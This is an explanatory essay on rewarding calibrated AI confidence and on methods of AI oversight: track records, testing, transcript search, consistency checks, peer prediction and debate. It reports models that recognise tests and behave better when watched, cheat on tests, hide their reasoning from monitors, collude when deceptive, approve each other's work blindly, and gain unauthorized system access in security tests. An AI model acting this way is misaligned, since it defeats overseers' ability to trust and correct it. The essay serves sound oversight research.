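Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k. Setting k to t/(1 − t) makes this positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

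The table shows the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Threshold | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the confidence threshold in each question. If it is unstated, a mild penalty will favor models that guess more and a harsh one will favor models that abstain more, and a model has no basis for choosing between the two. They also want the penalties in the main tests that developers already use, because the results of those tests can easily outweigh the results of a separate honesty test.

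Penalties for wrong answers don't suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, notes that attempts are useful in programming even when they might fail. A programmer can run code, see that it fails and discard it, but a reader can't detect an invented date so easily.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A refusal to answer shows only that the model's confidence is below the threshold for answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to state its confidence as a number after each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence.

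Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right and the model reports a confidence of q. Its expected reward is

0.6 − [0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²] = 0.36 − (q − 0.6)²

| Reported confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% (honest) | **0.36** |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, it earns p² on average, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.09 on average.

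Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, the model could benefit from deliberate errors even with the reward for correctness. An honest report on the 60% answer would score 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Deliberate errors would score higher whenever the best available answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

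### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They trained some copies on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of these questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained other copies on 15,000 math problems. Each copy then answered questions of the kind it had trained on and questions from several other tests.

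Calibration error in the table is the average gap, without squaring, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paragraph questions** | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
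| **Math problems** | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On the paragraph questions, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 63% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected if its stated confidence was always near 100%.

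The model's calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. A calibration error of 0.21 is like reporting 77% confidence and being right 56% of the time. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

Discrimination improved less than calibration. Given one right and one wrong answer to the paragraph questions, the model trained with the Brier penalty would report higher confidence in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained without it. The Brier-trained model scored 0.21 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. It could have scored about 0.235 by reporting 62% confidence in every answer, so most of the improvement came from no longer reporting certainty.

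The reward mattered more than the instructions. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence only cut its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

Before training one copy of the model on math, Damani and colleagues showed it 500 examples of a stronger model analyzing uncertainty. The copy's calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, lower than before any training.

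### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has extended the method and found weaknesses in it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a related method, DCPO, improved calibration in several models while keeping accuracy competitive. One of those models was twice the size of the one Damani and colleagues used.

But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models trained by either method mostly reported a few confidence values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. Those values give a user little help in deciding which program to trust. The paper proposes calculating confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, instead of having it write a number, and reports that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

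*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible cause. This type of training compares several of the model's own attempts at a question, so the model can learn only from confidence values it already produces. If every attempt reports 95%, there is no attempt reporting 30% to reward, even if 30% would have been better.

*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. That aim suggests the trade-off is still a concern, even though Damani and colleagues proved that, in theory, their reward creates no conflict between the two.

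### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) had 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

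The test also reports a "hallucination rate", or guess rate. In autumn 2026 the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

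These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes partly right answers and refusals. The table converts the rates into approximate results per 100 questions. (The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is worked out from its net score of 48.)

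| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with a penalty of 1, and Gemini 4 Argon would come first with a penalty of 9, assuming none of the models changed how often they answered.

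A model can lower its guess rate without becoming better calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100% confidence in its answers to 50 of 100 questions, 60% confidence in another 20, and almost none in the rest. If it answers the first 70 and declines the rest, it can expect to get 62 right and 8 wrong. Its guess rate is then 21% (8 of the 38 questions it didn't get right), and its net score is 54 (62 right minus 8 wrong). If it also declines the 20 it is less sure of, its guess rate falls to zero and its net score to 50.

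Guess rates have sometimes fallen sharply, but not steadily. On the older version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the newer version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The results don't show how the companies trained these models, so they can't establish whether calibration rewards caused these changes.

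Test makers have started to act on Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Artificial Analysis now weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding wrong guesses at 5% in its main index of AI models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Advice without an answer key

Calibration rewards require answers that someone can check. Damani and colleagues used questions with short answers that a program could mark. No program can mark advice on whether to change careers. A model that is calibrated on trivia and math may not be calibrated on such advice, since calibration in their experiments transferred only partly to unfamiliar types of questions, and even those had definite answers.

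Long answers also need more than one confidence figure. If a report contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36%. Reporting 36% would be honest, but the reader still wouldn't know which claims to check. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out how serious an error is and how many errors an answer contains.

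*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier calibration training covered confidence in single answers, not in whether an AI agent would complete a long, multi-step task.

A well-calibrated model may not stay that way, because stated confidence is itself a credibility cue. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human approval rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model is 60% sure, and raters prefer "90% sure" to "60% sure" in 60% of comparisons. By the standard formula for reward models, exaggerating raises the approval reward by 0.41 points, while it increases the Brier penalty by only 0.09. The model would therefore score higher by exaggerating if a developer added the two rewards with equal weight, and it would face no penalty for exaggerating if the last stage of training used approval alone.

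Damani and colleagues did not include such a stage after their calibration training, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would remain after one. A developer could keep the Brier penalty until the end of training and give it more weight, but would have to measure calibration again in the finished model to see whether this worked.

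## Track records, tests and competing advisers in AI oversight

AI oversight covers all the ways people check whether they can rely on an AI's statements and work, including measuring a finished model's calibration. The checks that distinguish skilled human advisers from those who only appear skilled require many fairly independent questions whose answers become known. They also require an adviser who changes little over time and behaves the same whether or not anyone is scoring the answers. AI models meet some of these conditions better than any person could, and others worse.

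### What AI makes easier

A human adviser may take years to build a long enough track record, but an AI can be tested on many questions quickly if the answers are already known. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) had two models answer about 37,000 questions and a third score the answers, which took the equivalent of 20 to 80 hours on one graphics chip. By the standards used earlier to tell skill from luck, that many independent questions could distinguish an adviser who is right 50.7% of the time from one who flips a coin.

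Overseers can also ask a model the same question in many wordings, each in a fresh conversation, whereas a person would remember her last answer. The extra wordings add little evidence about accuracy. If 1,000 questions each come in ten wordings, and the correctness of the model's answers to any two wordings of a question has a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 answers provide only about as much evidence as 1,220 independent ones. But rewording a question to hint at the user's preferred answer does show whether the hint changes the advice.

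The track record and test results of one copy of a model apply to every other copy with the same instructions and memory. By contrast, a consulting firm's past projects are weak evidence about the junior consultant it sends. The instructions and memory must match because even a short description of the user can make a model more sycophantic. Identical copies also make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy adds little.

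Finally, AI work leaves transcripts, which can be searched in a way that a human adviser's career cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search was too narrow and missed the set containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which turned up no other case as severe. A weakness of this last check is that a Claude model was judging the work of other Claude models.

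### Each version starts a new record

A model's track record applies to one version, and developers replace versions quickly. Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and had released Fable 5.2 by November 11.

Suppose the old version got 90% of 10,000 questions right, and accuracy typically rises or falls by 5 percentage points between versions. The old record predicts the new version's accuracy only to within about 5 points, however many questions it contains. A fresh test with 36 questions would be about as precise. When retesting is this easy, an overseer loses little by ignoring the old record.

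Rare failures are harder to test for. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves seriously less than once in 100,000 tasks, an overseer would need to see about 300,000 tasks without such a failure, and would have to start again with the next version. Developers therefore still rely on the records of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims their developer did not intend. Among the limitations of its assessment, it lists the possibility that behavior changes suddenly with scale.

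Bad records seem to carry over between model versions more readily than good ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of recently disclosed incidents in security tests. That makes sense, because a failure shows that a developer's methods can produce the problem, while one version's good behavior may disappear when the developer next changes the training.

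Online marketplaces have a similar difficulty. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites a result by Friedman and Resnick: where people can easily drop a bad name and start again, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. A developer can easily give a model a new version number, but can't easily drop its own name. Overseers could therefore keep a record for each developer of how often its models behaved worse in use than expected from their tests. The developer would have a reason to protect that record, since it has customers to lose. A model has no income of its own, and its training determines whether anything like concern for its reputation affects its advice.

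### When a model recognizes a test

Overseers can predict from test results how a model will behave in use only if it behaves similarly in tests. An ignorant forecaster who wants to be sure of passing a calibration test has to know what the test is, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested has some of that knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

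A model's test record can be misleading if the model recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 96% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.4% of them. If it misclassifies only 20% of its ordinary work as tests, it will misbehave in 8% of that work, which is 20 times the rate in the tests. A longer test would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.4% rate.

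AISI's figure doesn't show that this is happening, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audits use a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which a model's internal states suggest that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026) gives the results as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much these choices changed, or in which direction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for an older model, Mythos Preview. The three measures differ, so 29%, 43% and 96% do not form a trend.

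Other developers' models also recognize tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

Two studies have measured how awareness of being tested affects models' behavior, and their results differ. In one, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and true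 and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is because the model misunderstands what is being measured.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior, cut the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. For Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the post calls its findings very tentative. If they hold up, an overseer who had established that Fable 5.1 took little notice of such a line would have been wrong about its successor.

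The late version of o3 described earlier likewise kept its promises mostly when it expected a reward for honesty. So there is fairly strong evidence that models can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, though the size and direction of the difference vary by model and test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against excusing bad behavior in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. They studied an incident in which Mythos 5 targeted real people during an AISI security test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

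A high score on a test of ability can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound, since its monitoring may miss some. AISI caught one model cheating on a test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. An overseer could use impossible questions deliberately, because a model can pass them only by cheating.

Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning to learn how it interprets its task, but this is becoming less informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make it possible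 to monitor AI are weakening faster than they expected.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the center of oversight. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, and requiring developers to renew their authorization. To check a model's advice, an overseer could score a random sample of its ordinary work, chosen after the work is finished so that nothing marks those tasks as a test beforehand. Scoring the sample would still require someone who knows the right answers.

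### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some of the most important answers never become checkable. If an AI says that a safety plan cuts the risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, nobody will see enough disasters to score the claim. An overseer can still ask related questions and see whether the answers are compatible. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use checks such as these:

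| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 60% that a bill passes, 60% that it fails |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 60% that the bill passes, 45% that parliament approves it |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A can't be likelier than B | 30% that it passes by June, 20% that it passes by December |
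| And/or | The chances of A and B add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one | 40% for A and 50% for B, but 30% for both and 70% for at least one |

When a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong, and the inconsistency sometimes shows how much accuracy the forecaster has lost. Someone who gives a 60% chance to both passing and failing will have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the two questions, whatever happens. Lowering both forecasts to 50% guarantees a better score of 0.25.

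The gain is small, though. If the two forecasts add up to 100% plus an excess e, subtracting half the excess from each improves the average score by e²/4. An excess of 20 points worsens the score by only 0.01, while the gap between an ignorant forecaster and a good one can be 0.1 or more. So this check misses most of a forecaster's errors.

Consistency may still be a useful sign of skill if careful forecasters tend to be both consistent and accurate. Paleka and colleagues automatically generated consistency checks from a large set of questions and compared models' results on them with the models' Brier scores once the outcomes were known. More consistent models tended to be more accurate.

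That correlation does not guarantee that a consistent model is accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes all four checks in the table. A further check on conditional probabilities would catch it, because if A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both should be 25%, not 50%. But no consistency check catches a model that is certain of one coherent but entirely false story about the future, even though it could get the worst possible Brier score. Training a model to pass the checks would probably also weaken their link with accuracy, since a model can learn to make its probabilities consistent without learning anything about the world.

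### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction compares one adviser's reports with another's. The original method, published by Miller and colleagues in 2005 and described in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), rewards each report according to how well it predicts a randomly chosen peer's report. Honest reporting can then be the best strategy even if nobody ever learns the truth.

Suppose two reviewers independently read a proposal that is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each judges it correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks it is sound should expect the other to agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Without hearing her verdict, an outsider would put the probability that the other says "sound" at 0.5. Her score is the change her verdict makes to the logarithm of the probability of what the other reviewer actually said, so she gets ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if they agree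 and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if they don't.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | First reviewer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | **0.07** |
| Always says "sound" | Honest | −0.07 |
| Says the opposite of what she thinks | Honest | −0.21 |
| Says the opposite of what she thinks | Says the opposite too | 0.07 |
| Always says "sound" | Always says "sound" | 0.31 |

A reviewer earns more by being honest if the other reviewer is honest too. But the last two rows show that two reviewers who both reverse their verdicts earn as much as two honest ones, and two who approve everything earn more. A scorer who noticed that they approve everything would learn nothing from their reports and pay them nothing, but one who still assumed they were honest would pay them 0.31 every time.

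Qiu and colleagues adapted the method to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer was shown earns a score for how much it improved the estimate, and the procedure averages the scores over every pair. They prove that a model does best by answering honestly if the others are honest and everyone starts with the same expectations about how answers are related. If expectations differ, honesty is still nearly the best strategy in a large and varied enough group.

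The researchers then tested whether the scores could repair a dishonest model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers in which the one with the higher peer prediction score was treated as better. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model was about 60 times smaller than the model being trained. Having a larger model judge the answers directly worked less well.

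Weak scorers did surprisingly well in the other experiments too. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the scorer's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak scorer can't work out the answer itself, so it depends heavily on what it hears, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. A method that works with weak scorers would be very useful to people overseeing models more capable than themselves.

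The results are uneven, however. When an honest copy of a model competed with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, where chance would be 50%. With a scorer as large as 7 billion parameters, higher-scoring answers were slightly less likely to be correct, so direct judging was the better choice there.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This limits the score's usefulness, because an overseer can often check mathematical answers without it.

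Collusion remains a problem. With one scorer and four models answering, deceptive models did better than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A smaller scorer was less vulnerable to this. Something similar can happen without collusion, because models trained on similar text may share a false belief, and each one's mistake then helps to predict the others'. Qiu and colleagues did find similar patterns when the models came from different families, and when they tested a model from the disputed experiments on misleading human evaluators.

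Researchers have tried other designs. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks all the anonymized answers to a question, including its own. This is simpler, but an inaccurate answer could win if its style appeals to all the models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum, a relative of peer prediction that rewards answers for being more common than people predicted. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) applies reputation penalties to AI agents in marketplaces.

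### Debate before a weaker judge

Models that answer separately never have to respond to objections. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than defending it.

The early experiments were encouraging. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. AI judges chose the right one of two answers 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

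Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including math, programming and logic, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI that might be arguing for either answer. But when judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own. Debate seems to help most when the debaters have facts that the judge lacks and can prove them, for instance with a genuine quotation.

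Later work has moved closer to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AIs argue than after consulting one. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, people heard only one side.

Errors are harder to expose in complicated arguments. If one step in a 200-step argument is false, an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the bad step, and few judges will be persuaded by "there must be a mistake somewhere." *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win without doing far more computation than a dishonest one. The result is theoretical, and its proof requires the answer to be fairly stable, meaning that it doesn't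 depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is.

Skill in debate can also favor the wrong side, as it does for Harris's flat-Earther with his few rehearsed replies. In experiments, researchers usually have one debater defend the right answer, but if both AIs share a mistaken belief, neither will raise the objection that would expose it.

Advisers who repeatedly check each other's work may also stop checking. In *PROVE* (2026), an agent has to accept or reject a colleague's work. Accepting correct work or rejecting faulty work earns 1 point. Rejecting correct work loses 1 point, and accepting faulty work loses 1 point plus an extra penalty. If the agent hasn't looked at the evidence and the colleague is right with probability p, accepting scores higher on average than rejecting when the extra penalty is less than (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

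| Colleague is right | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The more reliable AI agents become, the harder it is to stop them from approving each other's work without reading it. In *PROVE*'s setting, the penalty had to exceed about 11 to prevent this. But when penalties are very large, a few rare disasters dominate what the agents learn. *PROVE* found that agents drifted towards accepting work blindly just by reflecting on feedback, and it proposes basing their rewards on verified evidence instead. A human client who hires two friendly consultants to review each other may face much the same problem.

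The last column of the table below shows whether the evidence comes from AI systems, from proofs, or only from an analogy with people.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Does AI oversight supply it? | Evidence so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record on checkable questions | Many independent questions whose answers arrive | Yes for short-term questions, seldom for distant or one-off ones | Leading AI systems score close to the best human forecasters | AI experiments |
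| An earlier version's record | Little change between versions | Only in part | Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently in peralice's test | AI experiment (one task) |
| Testing before release | Similar behavior in tests and in use | Doubtful | Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in all six models | AI experiments |
| Searching transcripts | Complete records and a reliable reviewer | Largely, if developers give access | Anthropic's first search missed an incident that a later one found | AI case records |
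| Rewarding honest confidence in training | An answer key and no stronger competing reward | For short factual answers | Much better calibration, but less so on unfamiliar questions | AI experiments |
| Approval threshold for stated confidence | Knowing how much the model gains from approval | Developers can only estimate it | Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the right threshold sorts proposals correctly | Theory |
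| Consistency checks | Many logically related questions | Yes | More consistent models tended to be more accurate | AI experiments |
| Peer prediction | Models that neither collude nor share mistakes | Doubtful when their training is similar | Qiu and colleagues had good results in mathematics and poor ones in general knowledge | AI experiments |
| Debate | Errors that an opponent can demonstrate to the judge | Depends on the question | Helped judges who lacked the facts, with mixed results elsewhere | AI experiments |
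| Holding developers to their models' past behavior | A name that the developer can't discard | Largely | Theory about online identities that Prost describes | Analogy |
| Fear of losing clients | An adviser who cares about future income | True of developers, unclear for models | Economic models and markets for human advice | Analogy |
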